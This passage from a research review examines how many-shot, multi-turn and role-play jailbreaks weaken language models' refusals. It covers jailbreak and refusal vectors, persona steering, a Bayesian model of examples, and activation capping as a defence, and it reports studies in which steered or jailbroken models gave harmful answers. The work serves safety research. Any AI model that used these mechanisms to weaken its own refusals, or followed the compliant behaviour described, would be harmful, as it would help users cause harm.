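Ball and colleagues suspected that the shared part was a reduction in perceived harmfulness. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, then removed that direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction test. The figures below are average success rates for attacks that all worked before steering.

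| Model | Full jailbreak vectors subtracted | Vectors without the harmfulness part subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors eliminated about 70% of their advantage over a random vector in the Vicuna models and Llama 2, about half in Qwen, and almost none in MPT. Some advantage remained in each of these models, so harmfulness is not the only useful part of the vectors. The table leaves out two smaller Llama models because their published averages and standard deviations for the reduced vectors are identical, which suggests a copying error. The jailbreak vectors also remained almost as similar to one another as before, so they must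 share something besides harmfulness. This could be a persona, an obligation to follow the prompt's instructions, or the effect of a longer prompt.

How much an attack lowered the harmfulness measure did not predict how well it worked. One role-play prompt asking for an evil confidant succeeded about 96% of the time in Qwen, although it lowered the measure relatively little. The persona explanation would fit this case, since a model playing a villain can recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. But a model that puts following instructions above avoiding harm could do the same.

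The jailbreak in the study most similar to a many-shot prompt gives the model a few inappropriate requests with answers and asks it to write more in the same format. It was very effective, and subtracting its vector reduced the success rate of attacks in general to 7% or less in the four models. But the prompt also tells the model that it is helping to train a classifier, so the vector includes more than the effect of the examples. Ball and colleagues did not test many-shot prompts, and they warn that these may work through distinctly different processes.

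Subtraction can also damage a model. It lowered Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 percentage points, compared with at most 5 in the other models. Qwen's near-perfect refusal rate is therefore weaker evidence about the mechanism than it seems.

### Loss of refusal or loss of perceived harm?

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describe jailbreaks as suppressing refusal. They compute candidate refusal directions from the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, at the formatting tokens after the request. They keep the direction that best makes the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed. Jailbreak prompts markedly reduced the cosine similarity between the model's last-token activation and this direction.

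This may be the same effect that Ball and colleagues attribute to harmfulness. The 2024 version of their paper says they used the end-of-instruction tag, where Zhao and colleagues would expect to find refusal. Ball and colleagues were aware of the problem and repeated the analysis with an average over the whole prompt, which generally showed a smaller fall in harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues also found that persuasively rephrasing a request sometimes made the model represent it as harmless, while gibberish strings and prompt templates mostly reduced refusal, and in some cases the model still represented the request as harmful.

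Multi-turn attacks are a useful comparison because they also build up context. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with innocent questions and gradually moves towards the harmful one. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the activations for the model's final answer moved towards the benign cluster when the prompt included earlier turns. This resembles Chen and colleagues' finding, and the analysis also used PCA axes fitted to single-turn examples.

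*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) seems at first to report the opposite. Husieva and Alvarez studied Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. A direction for harmfulness separated attacks from benign conversations more accurately as the conversations went on. This direction overlapped only weakly with the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones. They conclude that these attacks do not succeed by hiding harmfulness from the model.

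Both results can hold because attacks can move towards the original benign average while becoming easier to separate from benign conversations. Suppose three attacks have harmfulness projections of 9, 6 and 3 early on, and three benign conversations have 5, 4 and 1. The attack has the higher value in seven of the nine possible pairs of an attack and a benign conversation, so the AUROC is 0.78. Later, the attacks have 4, 4 and 3, and the benign conversations have 1, 1 and 0. The attacks' average has moved most of the way to the original benign average, but every attack is now above every benign conversation, so the AUROC is 1. The two results also come from different tokens, the user's messages in Husieva and Alvarez and the model's answers in the other study.

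Husieva and Alvarez's result is correlational, and they note that later turns may ask for harm more openly. Many-shot prompts, however, are openly harmful from the start. If the model still represents the final request as harmful after 256 examples, the attack must be changing how the model uses that information. The change could be, for example, a malicious persona or just a loss of refusal.

### Calculating the persona share

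To find out how much of the shift is along a persona direction, researchers would need the activation when the harmful request stands alone, a₀, and the activation at the same token after N harmful examples, a_N. The shift is

d = a_N − a₀

Its projection on a persona direction v is p = d · v / |v|, where |v| is the length of v. The persona share is the squared cosine of the angle between d and v:

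share = (p / |d|)²

If |d| is 10 and its projection onto the persona direction is 3, the projection accounts for 0.3², or 9%, of the squared length. The other 91% is perpendicular to the persona direction. Lengths are squared so that the parts add up to the whole, by Pythagoras's theorem. Here the perpendicular part has a length of about 9.54, and 3² + 9.54² is about 10².

Candidates for v include the evil persona vector that Su and colleagues used, a sycophancy vector, and the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues. Movement away from the default assistant has a negative projection on the Assistant Axis. Researchers should not add the shares for several directions, because this counts part of the movement twice when the directions overlap. For example, two identical vectors with a share of 9% each would appear to explain 18%. Researchers should instead project d onto the space that the vectors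 span.

A study needs to report the projection p along with the share, because squaring p removes its sign. If |d| is 10, a move of 3 units towards evil and a move of 3 units away from it both give a share of 9%. The share can also fall while the model moves further along the persona direction. For example, if p is 2 and |d| is 4 after four examples, the share is 25%. If p is 3 and |d| is 10 after 64 examples, the share is 9%.

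A persona component that makes up only 9% of the shift could still be responsible for all of the compliance, because the rest of the shift may not affect refusal. It could also be responsible for none of it, and only a steering test can distinguish between these possibilities.

### Controls

A share of 9% would mean little without comparisons that rule out simpler causes.

| Control | Simpler cause it tests for |
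|---|---|
| Benign examples of the same number and length, with helpful answers | A long prompt, the dialogue format, or repeated compliance |
| The same harmful requests, with refusals as answers | Harmful subject matter |
| Random directions in place of the persona direction | Chance overlap |
| Removing the refusal direction first | A loss of refusal that happens to overlap with the persona direction |

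Husieva and Alvarez controlled for length by placing harmless filler turns before a harmful request, matching the depth and length of a real attack. In many-shot prompts, the filler should also copy the layout of the harmful answers, because answer format can strongly affect refusal.

The control with refusals separates the assistant's behaviour from the topic. Suppose the projection on an evil vector rises by 3 units after harmful requests with compliant answers, and by 2 units after the same requests with refusals. Most of the rise then comes from the subject matter, and compliance accounts for only 1 unit. That 1 unit could overstate the persona effect, because the refusals may push the model towards its ordinary character. Comparing the result with the benign examples would help detect this.

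For random directions, the expected share is one divided by the number of dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which gives about 0.02%, so 9% would be far above chance. But chance is a lenient standard, because real activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone and many meaningful directions overlap more than random ones do. Ball and colleagues used a stricter one, comparing the jailbreak vectors with a vector for happiness and a vector for translating requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak. Both were markedly less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to one another.

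Removing the refusal direction matters most for deciding between the rival descriptions of the drift. Xie and colleagues give the formula for removing a unit vector r from an activation h:

h′ = h − (r · h)r

The same operation can be applied to the shift d and the persona direction. Suppose that |d| is 10, its projection on the persona direction is 3, and its projection on the refusal direction is −8, so the examples have greatly weakened refusal. Suppose also that the persona and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of −0.3, because evil characters rarely refuse. The fall in refusal then accounts for (−8) × (−0.3) = 2.4 of the 3 units of persona projection. After the refusal direction is removed from both vectors, the remaining projection is about 0.63, and the persona direction's share of d's original squared length falls from 9% to 0.4%.

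Correcting for refusal can also remove part of the persona's effect, because the examples may first bring out an evil character that then stops refusing. Results from before and after the correction are both worth reporting. If the persona direction's share of the shift stays high after the correction, that would be good evidence of a separate change along that direction, but if the share disappears, the examples may have either brought out the persona or only reduced refusal.

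### The closest existing measurements

Several of the studies above include parts of this calculation. Chen and colleagues varied the number of harmful examples but measured movement along axes for harmful and benign prompts. Su and colleagues measured projections on an evil vector, but for persona-aligned prompts in models they had fine-tuned. Ball and colleagues removed a competing direction and used random vectors, and Husieva and Alvarez matched the length of the context. Neither of these last two studies used persona directions or many-shot prompts.

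Llama-3.1-8B would be a practical choice for combining them, since its weights are public and it is vulnerable to the attack. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* places the peak of this model's refusal direction at layer 11, while Izawa and colleagues found that its persona directions settle only after a sharp turn at layer 14. Measuring only at layer 11 could capture the loss of refusal but miss a change of persona, so researchers would need to calculate the share at several layers.

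## A Bayesian model of examples and steering

Steering along a persona direction might change a model's answers through a different mechanism than the examples do. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of examples and the strength of steering in the same experiment. They used yes-or-no personality questions, including the psychopathy questions from the original many-shot work.

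A formula with four fitted numbers predicted the model's answers very closely. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that examples and steering both act on the model's belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. By "belief" they mean a probability that they infer from the model's answers. If they are right, their work gives the persona explanation a mathematical form and some of its best evidence. But the formula could also describe two unrelated effects that happen to add up.

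### Examples as evidence

Let c be the hypothesis that a certain persona is answering, let c′ be the hypothesis that it is not, and let x be the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the odds of c after the examples:

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, from before the examples. The second compares how well the two hypotheses predict the examples. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

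log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence ratio

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −4 to about 2%, and 4 to about 98%. In general, log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which rises with L along an S-shaped curve.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each example that contradicts it. Every example in their prompts gives the persona's answer, so c loses nothing and c′ loses that fixed amount each time. The evidence for the persona should therefore grow in proportion to N, the number of shots.

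Models learn less from later examples than this predicts. To allow for the power law that Anil and colleagues observed, the team assumes that the nth example's contribution is proportional to n^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1. The total over N examples then grows roughly as N^(1−α), so the log evidence ratio becomes γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant.

This exponent comes from observed behaviour, not from Bayes' rule. An ideal observer with the team's assumptions would learn as much from the hundredth independent example as from the first, so α would be 0. The final formula does not quite reproduce the power law, because once the log-odds are well above zero, the negative log probability of the persona's answer shrinks roughly as e^(−γN^(1−α)), which is eventually faster than any power law.

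It is also uncertain how well Bayesian inference describes chatbots. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an exact description of idealised transformers trained on suitable sequences, and as a good approximation in synthetic tasks such as linear regression.

### Steering as a change in the prior

For steering, the team assumes that an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. It also assumes that the directions are nearly perpendicular, and that the log-odds of a persona rise in a straight line with its strength β:

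log-odds = aβ + constant

Adding m times the persona direction raises β by m, and so raises the log-odds by a·m whatever the prompt contains. In Bayes' rule, the prior is the term that doesn't depend on the examples, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior. The complete model is:

log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here o(c|x) is the posterior odds, m is the steering strength, and b is the log prior odds without steering. The persona becomes more likely than not when the right-hand side passes zero, which happens at

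N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The assumption that the directions are perpendicular is only approximately true. *Stories in Space* (2026), which also uses steering along concept directions, reports that steering towards sadness affected a model's measured belief in anger too. A vector for psychopathy could similarly affect other traits.

Calling a·m a prior is also an interpretation, because anything that adds the same amount to the log-odds in every prompt would fit this term, including an effect on the final choice of answer unrelated to a persona.

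### A worked example

Suppose that b = −4, γ = 0.3 and α = 0.3. These numbers are invented. The log-odds after N shots are then

−4 + 0.3·N^0.7

They cross zero at about 40 shots. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds, they cross at about 27.

| Shots | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | −2.5 | 8% | 18% |
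| 20 | −1.6 | 17% | 36% |
| 40 | 0.0 | 49% | 72% |
| 80 | 2.4 | 92% | 97% |
| 128 | 5.0 | 99% | Over 99% |

The same steering shifts the log-odds equally at every number of examples, but its effect on the probability varies. It adds 3 percentage points with no examples, 23 points at 40 shots and almost nothing at 128. Someone who looked only at the probabilities might wrongly conclude that steering amplifies the examples, or that it stops working in long prompts.

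A lower prior delays the change. With b = −6 instead of −4, the model would need about 72 shots without steering. Anil and colleagues saw a similar delay after safety training.

### The experiment

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions. Three covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which psychologists call the "dark triad". The other two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and the team measured the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No".

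The persona answered "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so a model that had learned only to say "Yes" would match the persona half the time.

The team computed each steering vector as the difference between average activations at the final token of questions paired with contrasting answers. Persona vectors usually come from full replies, so a psychopathy vector made from single-word answers may differ considerably from an evil vector.

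The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, with 25 shot counts from 0 to 128. For each shot count and steering strength, the team averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples. They fitted a, b, γ and α to 725 of these averages for each combination of model and question set.

To test the formula, they left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted it to the rest, and predicted the results they had left out. They also compared the predicted and observed crossing points.

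| Test | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossing points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, same personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | Not reported |
| Traits with a higher prior, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | Not reported |

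Steering towards the persona moved the crossing point to fewer shots, and steering away from it moved the crossing point to more, while the curves kept much the same shape. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, much sooner than the smaller models. In Llama-3.1-8B, narcissism was harder to bring out than the other traits, whether by examples or by steering. The team suggests that the narcissism questions give a weaker signal of the trait, which would reduce the effect of both.

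The formula works only for moderate steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve for steering strengths between −3 and 3 on the dark-triad questions, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the nihilism questions. At much larger strengths, the probability moved towards 50%, even after many examples. In some other models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

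Steering was also most effective at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B. Izawa and colleagues found that persona directions settle later in both models, at layers 14 and 20 respectively. The steering vectors may therefore act on an earlier stage of the computation than ordinary persona vectors do.

### How much the fit shows

The correlation of 0.98 supports the claim that steering shifts the curve without changing its shape, because the team predicted results for steering strengths it had left out of the fit. The team didn't leave out any example counts, so the correlation doesn't show that the formula can predict what happens after 256 examples from what happens after 32.

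A high correlation is also fairly easy to achieve with these data. The probabilities range from near 0 to near 1, and many are close to 1 because the models adopt the personas quickly. Any S-shaped curve that rises in roughly the right place would correlate well with them. The crossing points are a stricter test because they depend on where the rise occurs. A comparison with a formula in which steering also changes the effect of each example would be stricter still, but Bigelow and colleagues do not report one.

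A smooth rise in the average is weak evidence that the model's belief rises gradually in any one conversation. If a model switched abruptly to the persona after 10 shots in some sequences and after 40 in others, the average over 100 sequences could still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than the raw data.

Other formulas fit such curves well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a different Bayesian formula, in which the log-odds grow in proportion to N rather than to a power of N. The paper compares this formula with a logistic curve and two kinds of power law on seven chatbot models, using reasoning tests, three personality sets and harmful requests. The average errors were nearly identical, at 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.160 for the logistic curve, and 0.164 and 0.168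 for the power laws. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Arora and colleagues say only that the models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning. Bigelow and colleagues go further by adding steering, a second variable whose effect the theory has to predict. Their evidence for a shared mechanism comes mainly from how the effects of examples and steering combine.

### One belief or two separate effects?

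If examples and steering both change one belief, their effects should add in log-odds, but two separate mechanisms could produce the same result. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the log-odds between "Yes" and "No" are the difference between their logits. If two mechanisms each add a fixed amount to either logit, their effects on the log-odds also add.

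In the worked example, 20 shots contribute about 2.4 and steering contributes 1. Suppose the examples make the model copy a pattern of answers, while steering makes it more psychopathic. If both effects add to the output logits, the total is −4 + 2.4 + 1 = −0.6, which gives a probability of about 36%, the same as if both had changed a shared belief.

Steering away from the persona doesn't distinguish between these accounts. Steering that subtracts 1 from the log-odds would move the crossing point from about 40 shots to about 56, even if the examples worked entirely by copying. So if steering weakens an attack, that does not by itself show that the attack worked through the persona direction, because steering can also offset an effect that comes from somewhere else.

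A better test is to hold the persona component at the value it has when the prompt contains no examples, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Under the simplest version of the shared-belief account, the examples could not then change the answer, so the probability in the worked example would stay at 2% even after 128 shots. If the examples worked by a separate route, the probability would still reach 99%. The researchers would have to hold the component constant in later layers too, because those layers might otherwise restore it.

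The shared account also predicts how far the activations should move. If the log-odds are linear in β, then examples that add 1 to the log-odds should move the activation as far along the direction as steering that adds 1. With the invented numbers, adding 1 takes about six shots. The shift along persona vectors that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 is encouraging for this account, but the size of the shift must also match the prediction.

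One of Bigelow and colleagues' own results suggests that a single fixed direction is too simple a model. They computed new psychopathy vectors with examples before the question, and adding the first example sharply reduced the vector's similarity to the original. When they scaled the vectors to equal length, those from many-shot prompts also steered the model less strongly than the original. They found this counter-intuitive and could not explain it. Perhaps, with examples present, the contrast between the two answers also captures whether an answer continues the pattern.

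Other work suggests that prompts and steering work in only partly similar ways. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that popular steering methods don't faithfully reproduce how prompts act, because the strength of a prompt's effect varies from token to token. Steering worked better when it allowed for this variation. The improved method still used a single direction in many cases, so the result is compatible with prompts and steering sharing a direction, but not with a prompt adding the same vector at every token. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) studied how a sentence in the prompt makes a model more likely to reuse that sentence's grammatical structure. Steering vectors reproduced part of this effect but not the full updating process.

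*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation will almost surely not match the activation from any prompt. Mishra and colleagues also tried prompts with many examples and found no match. The shared account could still hold, because the proof concerns exact equality across thousands of numbers, while Bigelow and colleagues need only one component to be shared. Two activations can have the same projection on a persona direction and differ in every other respect.

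### When the same answer hides a different state

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question with coin flips in *Same Answer, Different Future*. Their models read a record of heads and tails and predicted the next flip. The team also computed a steering vector from the difference between records with 75% and 25% heads. Coin flips involve no persona, but Bayes' rule gives an exact correct answer for them.

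When the team applied the vector at every token, as in ordinary steering, it shifted the log-odds in Llama-3.1-8B by a constant amount, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula requires. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew as the model saw more flips. In Qwen3-8B, the vector left the current prediction unchanged but shifted it by 1.0 to 2.3 once new flips arrived. So the formula's addition of steering and evidence does not hold for every model and task.

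The team also tried adding the vector only once, at the last few tokens of the record. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this changed the prediction about as much as a real difference in the record did, and in one case more. After the models saw 16 new flips, at most 12% of the steering effect remained in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 42% of the effect of a real record. In Qwen3-8B, at most 24% remained, compared with 43%. An unrelated passage of the same length did not weaken the steering effect in these models, so the new evidence was what weakened it.

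In Qwen3.8-27B, 34% to 61% of the steering effect remained, compared with 29% for a real record. The reason may be that most of that model's layers work differently from those of an ordinary transformer, but the experiment cannot separate this from other differences between the models.

Li, Wu and colleagues point out that Bigelow and colleagues' formula does not cover adding a vector once, so the rapid loss does not refute it. The loss does show that two states can produce the same answer but respond differently to later text. Researchers could run the same check on jailbreaks by using steering to match the compliance rate that a many-shot prompt produces, then adding the same few refusals to both conversations. If compliance then fell at very different rates, the two conversations would have had different internal states despite starting with the same compliance rate.

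### The flipped-label task

The formula also predicts learning that involves no persona. In one of Bigelow and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B labelled the sentiment of sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The examples scrambled the labels, so the model had to learn a new meaning for each one. The team computed a steering vector from the difference between the normal and scrambled labels.

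The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results, although the model needed substantially more examples than for the personas. The S-shaped curve and the way the effects of examples and steering add together are therefore not specific to personas. In the formula, c can stand for the rule "use the scrambled labels", and it could also stand for "answer every question", which is the task explanation of many-shot jailbreaking.

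The persona questions may involve a similar rule. A chatbot normally rejects psychopathic statements and accepts their opposites, and the examples show the reverse. A model could match most of them by learning to reverse its usual answer, without representing a psychopath. Balancing "Yes" and "No" answers does not rule this out.

Adding factual questions would help tell these explanations apart. After 64 psychopathic examples, a model that had learned to reverse its answers should deny that Paris is the capital of France, while a model playing a psychopath would have no particular reason to. The test would be inconclusive if the model had learned a narrower rule, such as reversing only its answers about morals.

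### From agreement to harmful answers

Agreeing with a psychopathic statement takes one word and is a much smaller step than answering a harmful request. A model might represent a psychopath and still refuse the request, or it might answer the request while rejecting every psychopathic statement.

Bigelow and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the probability of the persona's answer equals the model's belief in the persona. This is reasonable when a question asks directly about the trait. For harmful requests, the formula would need another step:

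P(comply) = p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₀

Here p is the belief in the persona, q₁ is the probability that the persona complies, and q₀ is the probability that the ordinary assistant complies. Suppose q₁ is 60% and q₀ is 2%. At the crossing point, where p is 50%, the model complies 31% of the time. Compliance reaches only 60% even when p is 100%. An over-obliging assistant might have a q₁ close to 100%, so the level at which compliance stops rising could help distinguish that persona from a malicious character that sometimes refuses.

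Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the version trained as a chatbot. The chatbot generally learned better from examples than the base model, but not on harmful requests from HarmBench. Their fitted formula gave the chatbot a lower prior for both harmful answers and the three dark personalities, and enough examples overcame the lower prior in both cases. So the same broad account can describe personality questions and jailbreaks, but success on the personality questions does not reliably predict how quickly a model will start giving harmful answers.

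Repeating the experiment with harmful requests would test the connection more directly. Researchers could vary the number of harmful examples and the strength of a psychopathy vector, and count complete harmful answers instead of single words. They would also need to steer with the refusal direction for comparison, because a vector that only weakened refusal could move the crossing point in the same way.

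## What steering along persona directions does to compliance

Steering experiments on personas measure whether a model gives malicious answers to innocent questions, whether it takes on a role, and whether it complies with harmful requests. Only compliance bears directly on jailbreaks, and a direction that produces one of these outcomes may not produce the others.

Steering with latent #10, for example, made GPT-4o give malicious answers to questions that it mostly had no reason to refuse. The evil scores that researchers use to check persona vectors similarly measure malice in answers to such questions. A high score shows that the model sounds evil when asked about a neighbour's lost wallet, but not that it would explain how to make a weapon.

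### Taking on a role

Lu and colleagues measured role adoption separately from harm. They chose 50 roles close to the default assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually play while still calling themselves AIs. They gave the model a system prompt for each role, then steered it along the Assistant Axis while asking about its identity, such as its name or origin.

Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to drop the AI identity. Qwen's responses often included an invented human past. Its economist character was born in São Paulo, and its debugger character had a human name and a decade of experience. Gemma took on nonhuman characters more often than human ones, while Llama took on both equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

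A model that claims to be an economist from São Paulo has left its default character, but it has not helped anyone do harm. If harmful examples only made a model leave its default character, many-shot jailbreaking would not work.

### Steering towards the Assistant

Lu and colleagues measured harm by steering the models while giving them the 1,100 role-play jailbreaks, most of which worked without steering. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, they asked Llama to play a violent eco-extremist and say how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. The unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered one suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

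If compliance means not refusing, steering therefore changed it much less than it changed harm. Part of the reason is that some questions in this set are harmful only when the character answers them. For example, a question about handling difficult exams is innocent unless the model is playing a notorious cheat. The low rate of harmful answers without a role prompt probably reflects many harmless answers as well as refusals. In a many-shot attack, the final request is usually harmful whoever answers it, so the model may have no harmless answer to give. Separate results for the openly harmful questions in the set, such as one about ransomware, would be more relevant to many-shot attacks.

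Steering away from the Assistant raised the success rate of the same jailbreaks only slightly, but the rate was already high and had limited room to rise. Testing the persona explanation requires asking the model a plainly harmful question, with no role prompt, while steering it away from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues' comparison of angels and demons suggests that distance from the Assistant would not be enough by itself to make the model comply.

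### Activation capping

Ordinary steering moves every activation, including those that were already normal. Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if it lies too far from the Assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the unit vector along the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is a threshold. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ, so the "cap" is actually a lower limit on the projection.

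In the earlier toy example, the Axis was (1, 0, 0), the default assistant was at (5, 0, 0) and a demon was at (1, 0, −3). With τ set to 4, capping moves the demon to (4, 0, −3). This makes it almost as assistant-like as the default but doesn't change the −3 that distinguishes it from an angel. Capping therefore doesn't remove a bad character, and helps only if the character has to be far from the Assistant to affect the answer.

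To choose τ, the team examined projections from 912,000 answers by the default assistant and by models playing other characters. They tried four percentiles and got the best balance between safety and capability at the 25th, which is also close to the default assistant's average. The paper describes a cap at the 1st percentile as stricter than one at the 25th, so it appears to count percentiles from the Assistant end. If so, about three quarters of the sampled answers were below the floor, presumably including many ordinary assistant answers, and the intervention is less selective than it first seems.

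Capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They reduced harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks by nearly 60% in relative terms, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Jailbreak success rates without steering ranged from 65.3% to 88.5% across the three models, so a 60% relative reduction would leave rates of about 26% to 35%.

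The figures are probably a little optimistic, because the team selected the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks. The team also tried the settings in longer conversations. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still played the information broker but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives, so a model can take on a role without complying. In the conversation where Llama had endorsed a suggestion of suicide, the capped model recognised signs of serious distress.

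Lu and colleagues found that capping along the first principal component of persona space, which is similar to the Assistant Axis, reduced harmful answers less than capping along the axis itself. So the exact direction seems to matter. Capping random directions at the same layers would show how much of the benefit comes from disturbing the model in general.

Capping could be a useful test of many-shot attacks because it changes only activations below the floor. If harmful examples left the model close to its default character, the attack would still work under capping. The test would need a lower floor, below the activations of nearly all ordinary assistant answers. Otherwise capping could weaken the attack by altering activations that the examples had not moved.

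### Steering the model's picture of its user

A persona direction can also represent the user. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built vectors for user traits such as selfishness and curiosity, and steered Llama 2 13B with them. They tested the model on 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to look less suspicious. Without steering, Llama answered 39% of them.

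Steering away from a selfish user raised compliance to 53%, while steering refusal directly reached 42% at best. The team also inserted the steered activations into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. The model described more innocent motives when they had steered away from a selfish user. They conclude that some user personas weaken refusals by making the model interpret dangerous requests more charitably.

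The claim that user personas have more influence than steering refusal directly is less well supported. With 100 requests, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance, and 53% was the highest of 26 steering results. A control vector for a user who prefers coffee to tea raised the rate to 45%, which is also higher than the rate with the refusal vector. The selfishness vector had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the refusal vector, so subtracting one is close to subtracting the other. Some of that similarity may come from the method, since the team built both vectors from yes-or-no questions answered "Yes".

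Later research makes the coffee result less surprising. *Persona Non Grata* (discussed below) reviews this research and reports that even benign steering can have unintended effects on safety, and that the overlap between steering vectors and refusal directions helps explain why some vectors harm safety more than others.

Many-shot jailbreaking probably doesn't work by changing the model's picture of its user. The user in such a prompt asks one harmful question after another, which should make the user seem less trustworthy and refusals more likely. The assistant's compliant answers could imply that the user has special permission, but this effect would be indirect.

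### When prompts and steering disagree

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same personas through prompts and through steering. They defined 25 personas using the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They tested about 380 prompts in eight areas, including violence, privacy and medicine, and counted unsafe answers with an automated classifier.

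In Llama-3.1-8B, a persona high in conscientiousness and agreeableness was one of the safest when a system prompt described it, giving unsafe answers 3.8% of the time. Steering the model towards the same two traits produced unsafe answers 81.8% of the time, the highest rate for any steered persona. A persona low in conscientiousness gave more unsafe answers when prompted (41.4%) than when steered (29.5%). How dangerous a persona looked therefore depended on whether the test used prompts or steering.

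The difference between steering and prompting remained when the team adjusted the steering strength until the personas were equally visible in answers to harmless questions. This suggests that the difference didn't arise simply because the steering was stronger than the prompts. The team also repeated the comparison at a quarter of the usual strength, where steering produced fewer unsafe answers overall than prompting. The rankings were still reversed (correlation −0.90, p = 0.037), but those figures match a ranking of only five personas, so this second check is weak on its own.

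Li, Yang and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. In Llama, the direction for conscientiousness points partly away from the refusal direction, so adding it weakens refusal regardless of what conscientiousness means. Neuroticism was the only trait whose direction pointed towards refusal, and steering towards it was relatively safe. They present this as a partial account for one model because it did not fully explain combinations of traits or other models.

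Gemma-3-27B and the two Qwen3.5 models were more vulnerable to prompts than to steering:

| Model | Unsafe answers with system prompts | Unsafe answers with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, the choice of persona made little difference to steering results. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, steering with the conscientious persona again produced the most unsafe answers, 60.0% compared with 28.8% for a neutral persona. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, showed no clear reversal.

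Llama's average of 61.8% suggests that many different personality vectors weaken refusals in this model, which researchers often use to study many-shot attacks. So if adding an evil vector to Llama raises compliance, that is weak evidence that the evil trait caused the increase.

The conscientious, agreeable persona also resembles the over-obliging assistant that the persona explanation allows for. When steered towards this persona, Llama gave organised, coherent help with harmful requests, as one would expect from such a character. But the model stayed safe when a prompt described the same character. Perhaps the vector works through its overlap with refusal, or the vector and the description represent different kinds of helpfulness. The steering result alone cannot show what a prompt full of examples would do.

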